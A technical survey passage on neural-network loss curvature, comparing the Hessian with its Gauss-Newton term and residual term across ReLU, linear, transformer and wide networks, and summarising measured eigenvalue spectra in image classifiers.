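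The Hessian $H$ did not align with $F$ or the empirical Fisher at the start, but all three soon pointed in nearly the same directions. $F$ and $H$ also had nearly the same trace, while the empirical Fisher had a larger one. Confident mistakes would make it larger, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. On the training data, the distance between $F$ and the empirical Fisher tracked the loss poorly, and the two matrices were very different for some networks with a low training loss.

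The same networks were used to test replacing $H$ with $F$ in practice. The Takeuchi information criterion, a formula from 1976, predicts the gap between training and test loss from the product of the inverse Hessian, which represents curvature, and the empirical Fisher, which represents noise. With both matrices computed on test data, it predicted the gap very well across models and data sets, and much better than the trace of the Hessian alone. Replacing $H$ with $F$ in the formula barely reduced its accuracy. These networks had only a few thousand weights, and the test covers only the directions of substantial curvature, because the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian were dropped before it was inverted.

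## The second derivatives of the network that are left out

In the residual term $R$, each output error multiplies a matrix of second derivatives of the network, $\nabla^2 f_k$. If these matrices are small, $R$ is small even when the errors are large and do not cancel. Their size and structure depend on the network's architecture and width. In a network of ReLU units, large parts of these matrices are exactly zero.

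### Products of weights and curved activations

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(u_j^\top x),$$

where $u_j$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Second derivatives that involve two different units are zero. For a single unit they are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial v_j^2} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial v_j\,\partial u_j} = \sigma'(u_j^\top x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u_j^2} = v_j\,\sigma''(u_j^\top x)\,xx^\top.$$

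The mixed derivative comes from multiplying weights in different layers, as in the two-weight network $z = ab$, and it remains even if $\sigma$ is linear. The second derivative with respect to $u_j$ comes from the curvature of $\sigma$.

A ReLU has slope 0 or 1 and no bend except at zero, where its second derivative does not exist. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU, the second derivatives therefore form the matrix

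$$\nabla^2 f = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & C \\ C^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which $C$ holds the mixed derivatives and the zero blocks belong to the two layers. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, illustrate this with one weight per layer and call such a matrix "block-hollow".

Deeper ReLU networks have the same pattern. Unless a unit's input is exactly zero, a small enough change to the weights switches no unit on or off. Near the current weights, the network is therefore a product of weight matrices and fixed diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. This product is linear in each weight matrix when the others are held fixed, so its second derivatives with respect to two weights in the same layer are zero.

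Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, obtained the result for the Hessian of the loss, one layer at a time. Let $\mathcal H_\lambda$ be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the sums that layer $\lambda$ feeds into its activations. Given $\mathcal H_\lambda$ and the layer's inputs, the Hessian block for the layer's weights follows immediately. One computes $\mathcal H_\lambda$ backwards from the output Hessian:

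$$\mathcal H_\lambda = B_\lambda W_{\lambda+1}^\top\, \mathcal H_{\lambda+1}\, W_{\lambda+1} B_\lambda + D_\lambda.$$

The diagonal matrix $B_\lambda$ holds the slopes of the activations, and $D_\lambda$ holds their second derivatives, each multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. The recursion for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the same but without $D_\lambda$. For piecewise-linear activations $D_\lambda$ is zero, so $H$ and $G$ have the same diagonal blocks.

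### What the zero blocks imply

In a ReLU network, $H$ and $G$ give the same curvature for any step that changes only one layer. The loss is locally convex in each layer's weights, and negative curvature appears only along steps that change at least two layers. In the two-weight example with a target of 4, $H$ and $G$ both have curvature 1 along each weight at $(1, 1)$ and differ only on steps that change both weights. The layer-wise block-diagonal approximations of $H$ and $G$ are the same matrix, so dropping $R$ adds no further error to a method such as K-FAC, which already ignores curvature between layers.

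The diagonal of $R$ is zero, so its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, is zero. $R$ therefore adds as much negative curvature as positive, and $H$ and $G$ have equal traces. With one hidden layer and one example, the eigenvalues of $R$ come in equal and opposite pairs. With more layers, only the sums of the positive and negative eigenvalues need to be equal in size. For example, the matrix of second derivatives of $abc$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ has eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1. In the two-weight example at $(1, 1)$, the eigenvalues of $G$ and of $H$ each sum to 2.

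It follows that, in these networks, the trace of the Hessian depends on the labels only through the trained weights. The sharpness of $H$ is also at least the largest eigenvalue of any single layer's block of $G$, because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least that of any of its diagonal blocks. Since the trace of $G$ is never negative, the eigenvalues of $H$ cannot all be negative. Botev and colleagues conclude that the loss has no strict local maximum at any point where it is differentiable.

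Equal traces are therefore not evidence that $R$ is small. Thomas and colleagues found nearly equal traces for the Hessian and the Fisher matrix in their trained classifiers, but in a ReLU network the two traces would be equal however large $R$ was. The trace also leaves out $R$ when it is used as a flatness penalty. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues, 2020) proposes penalising the trace of each layer's Hessian block during training. With piecewise-linear activations, this is a penalty on the trace of $G$.

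Sankar and colleagues also compared the spectra of each layer's blocks of $H$ and $G$ in VGG11, an image classifier with ReLU units. After training on CIFAR-10, the two spectra almost overlapped in each layer. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because the network also used batch normalisation, which divides by statistics of the batch and can make the within-layer blocks of $R$ nonzero.

All of this holds only between the kinks. A training step of ordinary length moves many units across their kinks, where the slope of the loss jumps. Neither $H$ nor $G$ contains these jumps, although they affect the average loss much as curvature does. Rounding off the kink turns the jump into a second derivative. For very wide networks with a smooth version of ReLU, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*, found that the expected trace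 of $R$ at the start of training is positive.

### Exact results for linear networks

If the activations are the identity, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, $f = W_L \cdots W_1 x$. It can only represent linear maps, but its loss is still not convex in the weights, and both terms of the Hessian have explicit formulas. Singh and colleagues derived them for squared error. In $R$, the data appear only through one matrix,

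$$\Omega = \frac1N\sum_n \delta_n x_n^\top,$$

the average product of output error and input. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, each unit contributes its own copy of the block

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \Omega \\ \Omega^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

to $R$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $R$ are therefore the singular values of $\Omega$ with both signs, each repeated $m$ times. If $\Omega$ has rank $s$, then $R$ has rank $2ms$.

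This is a strong form of the cancellation described in the previous section. At the best linear fit, the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs and $\Omega$ is zero. If the hidden layers are wide enough for the network to represent that fit, $R$ is also zero there at any depth, even if every example has a large error.

The rank of $G$ follows a different rule. Let $r$ be the rank of the inputs' covariance matrix, $K$ the number of outputs, and $q$ the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the hidden widths. Singh and colleagues prove that

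$$\operatorname{rank}(G) = q\,(r + K - q),$$

provided that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, as random initial weights almost always do. This number is also the dimension of the set of $K$-by-$r$ matrices of rank $q$, so $G$ has one nonzero eigenvalue for each independent way of changing the map from inputs to outputs.

Suppose the inputs have rank 100 and there are 10 outputs. With a hidden layer of 50 units, the network has 5,500 weights, $G$ has rank 1,000 and $R$ has rank at most 1,000. With 500 hidden units, there are 55,000 weights and $G$ still has rank 1,000, but $R$ can have rank up to 10,000. With only 5 hidden units, the rank of $G$ falls to 525. Singh and colleagues show that for any depth, the rank of the full Hessian depends on the sum of the hidden widths, while the number of weights grows with their squares. Their formulas closely matched the numerical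 ranks they measured in networks with ReLU and tanh activations.

Depth affects the size of the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, study a linear network with $L$ layers on data with no preferred direction. The inputs have the identity as their covariance, and the target map has $r$ equal singular values (here $r$ is the rank of the target). The initial weights align with the target, and in every layer the nonzero singular values equal the same number $\mu$. $G$ then has only two distinct nonzero eigenvalues:

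| Eigenvalue of $G$ | How many |
|---|---|
| $L\mu^{2(L-1)}$ | $r^2$ |
| $\mu^{2(L-1)}$ | $r\,(d_0 + d_L - 2r)$ |

Here $d_0$ and $d_L$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The ratio of the eigenvalues is exactly $L$ because of how many layers can produce each kind of change. The network maps $r$ input directions to $r$ output directions, and any of the $L$ layers can produce a change within these directions, so the layers' contributions to the curvature add up. Only the first layer can make the network respond to a new input direction, and only the last can make it produce a new output direction. The two-weight network at $(2, 2)$ has $L = 2$, $\mu = 2$ and a single input and output, so the formula gives the eigenvalue of 8 found earlier.

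Under gradient descent $R$ shrinks exponentially in this setting, so the eigenvalues of $H$ soon approach those of $G$. In a simulation with three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and a target of rank 4, Deng and colleagues counted 16 large eigenvalues and 72 small ones, with a ratio of about 3 between large and small, as the formula predicts. The ratio also tracked the depth from two to seven layers when they added tanh activations. A ratio equal to the depth is modest, and they accept that unbalanced data also separate the eigenvalues, but their result shows that the gap can exist with balanced data.

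### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and several of their parts make the within-layer blocks of $R$ nonzero.

Many transformers use smooth activations such as GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below it. For a GELU unit with input 1, incoming weight 0 and output weight 1, the activation has a slope of 0.5 and a second derivative of about 0.80. Under squared error with an output error of −1, $G$ is 0.25 and $R$ is about −0.80 for the incoming weight. The curvature in that weight is therefore about −0.55, whereas in a ReLU network it could not be negative.

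Gated units multiply the outputs of two weight matrices element by element. The product creates mixed second derivatives between two matrices of the same layer, even if the gate is piecewise linear.

Layer normalisation rescales each vector of activations to a standard size. Suppose that a weight matrix $w$ feeds only into such a step, so that multiplying $w$ by a positive number leaves every output unchanged. Differentiating this fact gives

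$$(\nabla^2 f_k)\,w = -\nabla f_k,$$

with both derivatives taken in $w$. The block for $w$ therefore cannot be zero unless the gradient is.

Some models also use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits. Tying the two weights in $z = ab$ gives $z = a^2$, whose second derivative is 2. The mixed derivative between layers becomes part of the shared weight's block. Reusing a filter across an image, as convolutional networks do, doesn't create such a second derivative, because the layer's output is still linear in the filter.

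Attention needs a closer look. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, multiplied by a value matrix $W_V$. The weights in the average come from a softmax over scores, and two more matrices, for queries and keys, compute the scores:

$$F = A\,X\,W_V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $X$ holds one token vector per row and $d$ is the length of a query. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived every block of $G$ and $R$ for one such layer with squared error. Each row of $A$ is a probability distribution over tokens, and the blocks depend on its moments, such as the mean and covariance of the token vectors under that distribution:

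| Block | Attention moments in $G$ | Attention moments in $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value with value | mean | block is zero |
| Value with query | mean and covariance | covariance |
| Query with query | covariance | third central moment |
| Query with key | covariance | covariance and third central moment |

The value block of $R$ is zero because the layer's output is linear in $W_V$. The diagonal blocks for the query and key matrices are nonzero because the softmax is nonlinear. If a token attends to only one other token, the covariance and third moment of its attention distribution are zero, so it contributes only to the value block of $G$.

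Ormaniec and colleagues removed the softmax from the formula to isolate its effect. Each matrix's own block of $R$ then vanishes, as in a ReLU network, but the mixed blocks between different matrices remain. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that the softmax could therefore explain Park and Kim's earlier finding that networks with attention have a larger number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, though of smaller magnitude, than convolutional networks. Replacing the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ with a single matrix removes the mixed derivatives between queries and keys but leaves the curvature of the softmax. $R$ thus depends on both the function and how one writes it in terms of weights.

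The blocks also grow at different rates with the scale of the token vectors. In the formulas, the value block of $G$ grows as the square of the scale and the query block as its sixth power. The query block of $R$ grows as the fifth power, ignoring the change in the errors. Ormaniec and colleagues checked this at initialisation on a single GPT-2 block, using cross-entropy on a digit-addition task. The query block of the full Hessian grew as the fifth power, which suggests that it consisted mostly of $R$. Its entries were about a hundred times smaller than those of the value block, so $R$ may dominate some blocks without much effect on the sharpness. Adding layer normalisation before the attention layer made the two blocks' growth rates much closer.

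The value block of $R$ is zero for an attention layer that feeds directly into the loss. In a stack of layers, curvature from later softmaxes and activations enters the recursion of Botev and colleagues through $D_\lambda$ and its equivalents, and it also reaches the earlier value matrices. However, if the matrix that produces the logits is not tied to the input embedding, the logits are linear in it, so its block of $R$ is exactly zero whatever layers come before.

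### Why width shrinks the residual term

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show that the second derivatives of a network's output shrink relative to its gradient as the hidden layers get wider. Their simplest case has $m$ hidden units with a smooth activation, fixed output weights $v_i = \pm 1$ and a single number as input:

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

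The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the output at a constant size as $m$ grows. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of $m$ terms of order $1/m$, so it also stays constant. The second derivatives form a diagonal matrix with entries $v_i\sigma''(w_i x)x^2/\sqrt m$. The largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix, which limits the curvature in any direction, is its largest absolute entry, so it falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

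Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations, where $m$ is the smallest hidden width. The scaling holds within any fixed distance of the initial weights. For squared error, this region includes the solution that gradient descent finds.

Even when the eigenvalues of $R$ are small, $R$ can matter because there are many of them. Suppose the same network has 10,000 ReLU units, and all the weights in both layers are trainable and start as standard normal random numbers. For one example with input 1 and an output error of 1 under squared error, about half the units are active. Each active unit gives $R$ eigenvalues of 0.01 and −0.01, while $G$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue of about 1. $R$ therefore hardly changes the sharpness, but the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the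 squared eigenvalues) is about 1 for both matrices. In the thousands of directions where $G$ is zero, $R$ is the whole Hessian. A damping constant of 0.001 would be a tenth of the magnitude of the curvature that $G$ leaves out there.

Jacot and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected networks with smooth activations, as the hidden widths go to infinity with a fixed number of training examples. The largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$ goes to zero, but at the start of training its Frobenius norm does not. The product $GR$ also goes to zero, so the directions in which one matrix is large are directions in which the other is small. The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are then approximately those of $G$ together with those of $R$, and for every power $k$

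$$\mathrm{tr}(H^k) \approx \mathrm{tr}(G^k) + \mathrm{tr}(R^k).$$

For $k \ge 3$ the contribution of $R$ to the trace vanishes. Jacot and colleagues tested this prediction on 256 shrunken images of digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units and averaging over 250 random initialisations. The first four traces matched the prediction, and $R$ affected only those for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, mostly early in training. As the errors shrink, the Frobenius norm of $R$ goes to zero.

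Width does not help every architecture. Liu and colleagues show that the second derivatives generally stay large if the network contains a narrow layer, even a linear one, or if a nonlinear function $\phi$ follows the output. In that case the second derivatives are

$$\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \phi'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

As the width grows, the term with $\nabla^2 f$ shrinks, but the term with $\phi''$ does not, because the gradient keeps its size. This is another reason to count the softmax as part of the loss, since otherwise $R$ would contain the term with $\phi''$ at any width.

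### Networks that learn features

The second derivatives of the outputs measure how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move. If they stay close to zero throughout training, the Jacobian hardly changes, and the network behaves like its linearisation at the initial weights. Researchers describe this state with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the output gradients for pairs of inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that if no eigenvalue of the outputs' second-derivative matrices exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size within a distance $\rho$ of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon\rho$ in that region.

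When a network learns features, what its hidden units respond to changes, and so do its Jacobian and kernel. By the same bound, its second derivatives cannot be negligible over the distance its weights move. In the networks that Liu and colleagues analyse, this distance stays roughly constant as the width $m$ grows, although each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$.

Liu and colleagues discuss a criterion from earlier work by Chizat and Bach for when a network stays close to its linearisation:

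$$\|f - y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2} \ll 1.$$

For squared error with one example and one output, the left side equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$ divided by that of $G$. The standard scaling for wide networks makes this ratio small by shrinking $\nabla^2 f$. Multiplying the outputs by a large constant also makes it small if the outputs start at zero, because the error then becomes small relative to the outputs' sensitivity to the weights.

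Scaling the outputs down makes $R$ larger relative to $G$. Jacot and colleagues divide the output of a network of width $m$ by a further $\sqrt m$ and multiply the learning rate by $m$. This scaling is known as the mean-field limit, and under it the kernel changes during training. After multiplication by the learning rate, $G$ is unchanged and $R$ is $\sqrt m$ times larger. In the example with 10,000 units, the eigenvalues of $R$ grow from ±0.01 to ±1 for the same output error, as large as the only nonzero eigenvalue of $G$. Jacot and colleagues suggest that a Frobenius norm of $R$ far above that of $G$ may be characteristic of networks that learn features. Their calculation covers only the start of training, because their method does not describe how the kernel changes afterwards.

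## Measured spectra in image classifiers and small networks

Most measurements of the Hessian $H$ and its two terms in image classifiers date from 2017 to 2024 and use cross-entropy. Researchers agree that the largest eigenvalues of $H$ come from the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. They disagree about the residual term $R$, which some found negligible after training and others found larger than $G$.

### One large eigenvalue per class

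Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue of $H$ for networks of a few thousand weights. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero (the bulk), and a few isolated ones (the outliers) were far larger.

To see what sets the number of outliers, they drew artificial data from up to 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 30 units to tell the clusters apart. ReLU networks had about one outlier per cluster, but the count depends on where one draws the line between outliers and bulk. After training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, three rules gave these counts:

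| Clusters | Cut at the largest gap | Cut at the largest ratio | Cut at the bend in the sorted eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

With tanh units, the rules gave inconsistent counts of outliers. For ten clusters, the largest gap gave two and the largest ratio gave four. In another test, on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits, hidden layers of 10 to 70 units produced nearly the same large eigenvalues. The data therefore seemed to determine the outliers, while the size of the network seemed to determine the bulk.

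Sagun and colleagues measured only $H$ and argued that its outliers come from $G$. If the examples of each class resemble one another, their output gradients form about as many groups as there are classes, and $G$ has about that many large eigenvalues. They ignored $R$, assuming that the output errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. They supported this with the negative eigenvalues of $H$, which can come only from $R$. After training, these were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers, so they concluded that $R$ was small, unless it contributed much more positive curvature than negative.

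This inference can fail because positive curvature in $G$ can outweigh negative curvature in $R$, so the size of $R$ has to be measured directly. In the two-weight example with squared error and a target of 4, $R$ has eigenvalues 1.75 and −1.75 at weights (1.5, 1.5), but both eigenvalues of $H$ are positive.

### Separating the terms in a large classifier

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, estimated the spectra of $H$, $G$ and $R$ separately. The main network was VGG11, a convolutional classifier with 28 million weights, trained with cross-entropy on 5,000 MNIST images per class. Papyan ran 128 steps of the Lanczos method and kept only the latest three vectors in memory. This let the calculation run on a single graphics processor but sometimes produced duplicate eigenvalues.

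At the end of training, the outliers of $H$ and $G$ were in approximately the same places, and $R$ had none. On the training images, the bulk of $H$ closely matched that of $R$, while the bulk of $G$ was much smaller. On test images, the bulk of $G$ was comparable to those of $H$ and $R$, and the upper end of the bulk of $H$ came from $G$.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) calls the comparison a "knockout" experiment, in which one removes a matrix and checks which features of the spectrum disappear. Removing $G$ from $H$ eliminated the outliers, and removing $R$ shrank the bulk considerably.

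The spectrum of $R$ was almost perfectly symmetric about zero on test images, which agrees with the assumption Sagun and colleagues needed. Its tails followed a power law with an exponent of about −2.7, so eigenvalues ten times as large were about 500 times as rare. Earlier theoretical work had assumed a semicircular spectrum, which has sharp edges and no tails. With a power law, $R$ can contribute much more curvature in a few directions than in a typical one.

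### Why classes produce outliers

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explains the outlier eigenvalues of $G$ by writing $G$ as a Fisher matrix, an average over the gradients for every possible label. The mean gradient is not subtracted, so any direction that many gradients share produces a large eigenvalue.

A direction shared by many vectors can produce by far the largest eigenvalue of their average outer product, even if it is a small part of each vector. Suppose 5,000 vectors in a million dimensions each consist of the same vector of length 1 plus independent random noise of length 10. The shared vector makes up about 1% of each squared length, but it gives an eigenvalue of about 1, while the noise is spread over 5,000 eigenvalues of about 0.02 each.

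In a trained classifier, the gradients for the true label are close to zero on average. The gradients for the wrong labels cluster by the true class of the image. An image of a cat labelled as a dog and another labelled as a ship have similar gradients, since either label would push the network away from "cat". The $C$ classes give $C$ cluster centres, which produce the $C$ outliers. Papyan calculated the outliers' approximate sizes from the inner products between the centres, without computing the eigenvalues of $G$ itself. The approximation was close for VGG11 trained on different amounts of data, and the same structure appeared in two other architectures.

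The clusters form during training. On ImageNet, a data set of more than a million photographs, the average gradients at first grouped by the hypothetical label. They grouped by true class only after about 10 of the 350 epochs (passes through the data) in one network and 18 in another.

In the 2020 paper's finer breakdown of $G$, the average over all the gradients gives one eigenvalue above the other outliers, and the differences between wrong labels within a class give about $C^2$ smaller eigenvalues. In the paper's general picture, these smaller eigenvalues lie between the outliers and the bulk, but for VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, they lay below the main bulk of $G$ and were visible only on a logarithmic scale. *DOME* (2025), a paper on filtering sharp directions out of stochastic gradients, cites this count of about $C^2$ outliers in $G$, of which $C$ are much larger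 than the rest.

Ghorbani and colleagues found large outliers in networks without batch normalisation and outliers much closer to the bulk in networks with it, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Papyan's networks used batch normalisation and still had clear outliers. The normalisation statistics may explain the difference, because the outliers returned when Ghorbani and colleagues normalised with averages over the whole data set instead of over each batch.

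### How much of the bulk is the residual term

Sankar and colleagues found that the spectra of $H$ and $G$ nearly overlapped in each layer of VGG11. The same was true for the whole network, in nearly the same setting as one of Papyan's. They did not plot the spectrum of $R$ because most of its eigenvalues were approximately zero, and they cited Sagun and colleagues in support. Papyan, by contrast, concluded that $R$ is "never negligible compared to" $G$ and is sometimes the larger of the two.

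Part of the disagreement comes from the scale of the plots. In a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 training images, most eigenvalues of any of these matrices are close to zero, and the rest of the bulk looks flat on an axis that includes the outliers. Two spectra can overlap almost perfectly on such a plot even when their bulk eigenvalues differ by a large factor. Papyan's conclusion comes from plots that zoom in on the bulk.

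The relative size of $G$ and $R$ also depends on the stage of training. When Papyan followed VGG11 through training on CIFAR-10, the spectrum of $G$ grew relative to the edge of the bulk of $R$, peaked when the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible by comparison. A measurement taken only near the peak would therefore suggest that $R$ hardly matters, even though it is the larger term by the end of training.

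The late decline of $G$ relative to $R$ is the opposite of the trend in the earlier calculation for cross-entropy, where $R$ shrinks relative to $G$ as the logits grow. That calculation assumed a homogeneous network with correct classifications, whose logits grow because all its weights do. It does not apply to a network with batch normalisation, because scaling up the weights before a normalisation step does not change the logits. It is therefore unclear whether the decline is typical of cross-entropy.

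The amount of data also affects the comparison. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated the full spectrum of $H$ for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the network does not reach zero loss. They did not estimate the spectra of $G$ and $R$. At the end of training, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 in their units, and the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449. The sums of squares, which give less weight to eigenvalues near zero, were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones. On CIFAR-10, the sums of squares were 0.025 and 0.179. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that Sagun and colleagues found such small negative eigenvalues because small data sets let a network fit every example.

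Adding $G$ can only raise the eigenvalues of $R$, so $R$ must have at least as much total negative curvature as $H$. On ImageNet, $R$ was therefore substantial even after training. However, the estimated density is slightly smoothed, which spreads eigenvalues at zero equally to both sides and makes the first pair of sums look more balanced than the eigenvalues are.

### The start of training

Negative curvature is strongest at the beginning of training. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of $H$ at the random initial weights but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of training. Since only $R$ can make eigenvalues of $H$ negative, the Gauss-Newton approximation was poor at the start and improved quickly, at least along the directions of most negative curvature.

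How poor the Gauss-Newton approximation is depends on the scale of the initial weights. Vysogorets and colleagues studied two small networks without biases, a fully connected one trained on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10. They built on earlier research on the "Goldilocks zone", a range of initial scales in which positive curvature outweighs negative curvature. They measured this excess as the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The excess was high where the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term $G$ was at least about as large as that of the omitted term $R$, and close to zero elsewhere.

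They also showed that the size of the weights is not the underlying cause. Multiplying all the weights of a network with $D$ layers by $\alpha$ and using a softmax temperature of $\alpha^D$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. This multiplies both $G$ and $R$ by $\alpha^{-2}$, so their ratio stays the same.

A large $G$ at the start did not guarantee successful training. In the convolutional network, $G$ dominated when the initial weights were 1 to 18 times their usual size, but above 1.8 times the network learned nothing at any learning rate tested. When the initial weights were very small, $R$ dominated at first. The weights then grew until $G$ dominated, after which the network trained normally if the learning rate was suitable.

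These measurements use random 50-dimensional slices, which mix all the eigenvectors of a matrix, so they show which term dominates in typical directions but not the exact size of the largest eigenvalues. Vysogorets and colleagues checked their measure of positive curvature against a separate estimate of the trace.

### Sharpness under squared error and cross-entropy

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, compares squared error and cross-entropy on the same network. The network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness under squared error rose throughout training, except for a brief dip at the start. Under cross-entropy it rose for most of training and dropped near the end, when the output Hessian shrank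 on confidently classified images.

At larger learning rates, the sharpness stops rising earlier. On a quadratic bowl, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. When the network's sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector and the loss spiked. Instead of diverging, training settled into a state that Cohen and colleagues call the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stays just above the threshold and the loss falls unevenly. The sharpness was very slightly above the threshold under squared error, and a little further above it under cross-entropy. Lowering the learning rate during training immediately made the sharpness rise again.

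In two runs on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ closely approximated the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, even when the sharpness fell late in training. One run used all ten classes with cross-entropy, and the other separated aeroplanes from cars with the logistic loss. $G$ would therefore work almost as well as $H$ for choosing a stable learning rate in networks like these.

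The rise in sharpness still depends on the network's second derivatives, because under squared error $G$ would stay constant in a linearised network. In the VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained with near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ can therefore match the sharpness throughout training even though a linear model of the network from any early point fails badly. Cohen and colleagues also found that the sharpness rose less in wider networks, whose second derivatives are smaller relative to their gradients.

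No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured $R$ under both losses on the same network. Tang and colleagues give only theoretical bounds for cross-entropy, under which both terms shrink as the predictions approach the labels. They note an exception for networks that reconstruct images with a separate binary cross-entropy for each pixel, where curvature can remain if some pixel probabilities never approach their targets. Papyan's finding that $R$ overtakes $G$ late in training therefore has no counterpart for squared error, where theory predicts that $G$ remains and $R$ vanishes if the network fits every example.

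### Why matching outliers do not make the matrices match

$H$ and $G$ agree best on their few largest eigenvalues, and the others can still differ substantially. In the two-weight example with a target of 4, moving both weights from 2 to 2.1 gives an output error of 0.41. The largest eigenvalue is 8.82 for $G$ and 9.23 for $H$, a difference of about 4%. The other eigenvalue is 0 for $G$ and −0.41 for $H$, so the loss curves downward in a direction where $G$ has zero curvature.

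In large networks, the remaining eigenvalues are numerous enough to matter collectively. For a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues near zero made up almost half of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of $H$. Studies that report only the sharpness miss this part of the spectrum.

Two matrices with identical spectra can still differ, because their eigenvectors can differ. The diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1) and (1, 10) have the same eigenvalues, but the steep direction of one is the shallow direction of the other. How well the top eigenvectors of $H$ and $G$ agree depends on how far the outliers stand above the bulk of $R$. As a simple model, suppose that $G$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue $g$, and that $R$ is a large random symmetric matrix, independent of $G$, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution from −1 to 1.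 If $g$ is above ½, random matrix theory gives $g + 1/(4g)$ for the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $1 - 1/(4g^2)$ for the squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and that of $G$.

| $g$ | Largest eigenvalue of $H$ | Squared cosine between top eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.99 |

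Vysogorets and colleagues use this kind of transition to explain why positive curvature disappears so abruptly when $G$ becomes small. The bulk of $R$ then absorbs the outliers. The semicircle is a simplification, because the tails Papyan measured are much heavier and because real $G$ and $R$ come from the same network and are not independent.

There is less direct evidence on eigenvectors than on eigenvalues. For a ResNet-32, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the outlier eigenvectors of $H$ with those of the average outer product of the batch gradients, a relative of the empirical Fisher. About 99% of the squared length of the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors lay in the space spanned by the outlier eigenvectors of the other matrix. This supports the agreement between $H$ and $G$ in the steepest directions, but the comparison did not include $G$ itself or cover the bulk of the spectrum.

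In the last row of the table, the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of $G$ match those of $H$ to about 1%. $G$ is zero in every other direction, but about half of the other eigenvalues of $H$ are negative. If the true curvature along one of these negative directions is −0.5 and a Gauss-Newton method adds a damping constant of 0.1, the method divides the slope by 0.1, as if the loss curved slightly upward there.

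## Measured curvature in transformers and language models

Only measurements can show how far the output errors of a language model cancel in the residual term $R$, but most published spectra of large language models are of the Hessian $H$ alone. Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ by estimating both spectra in the same transformer.

### One transformer, three batch sizes

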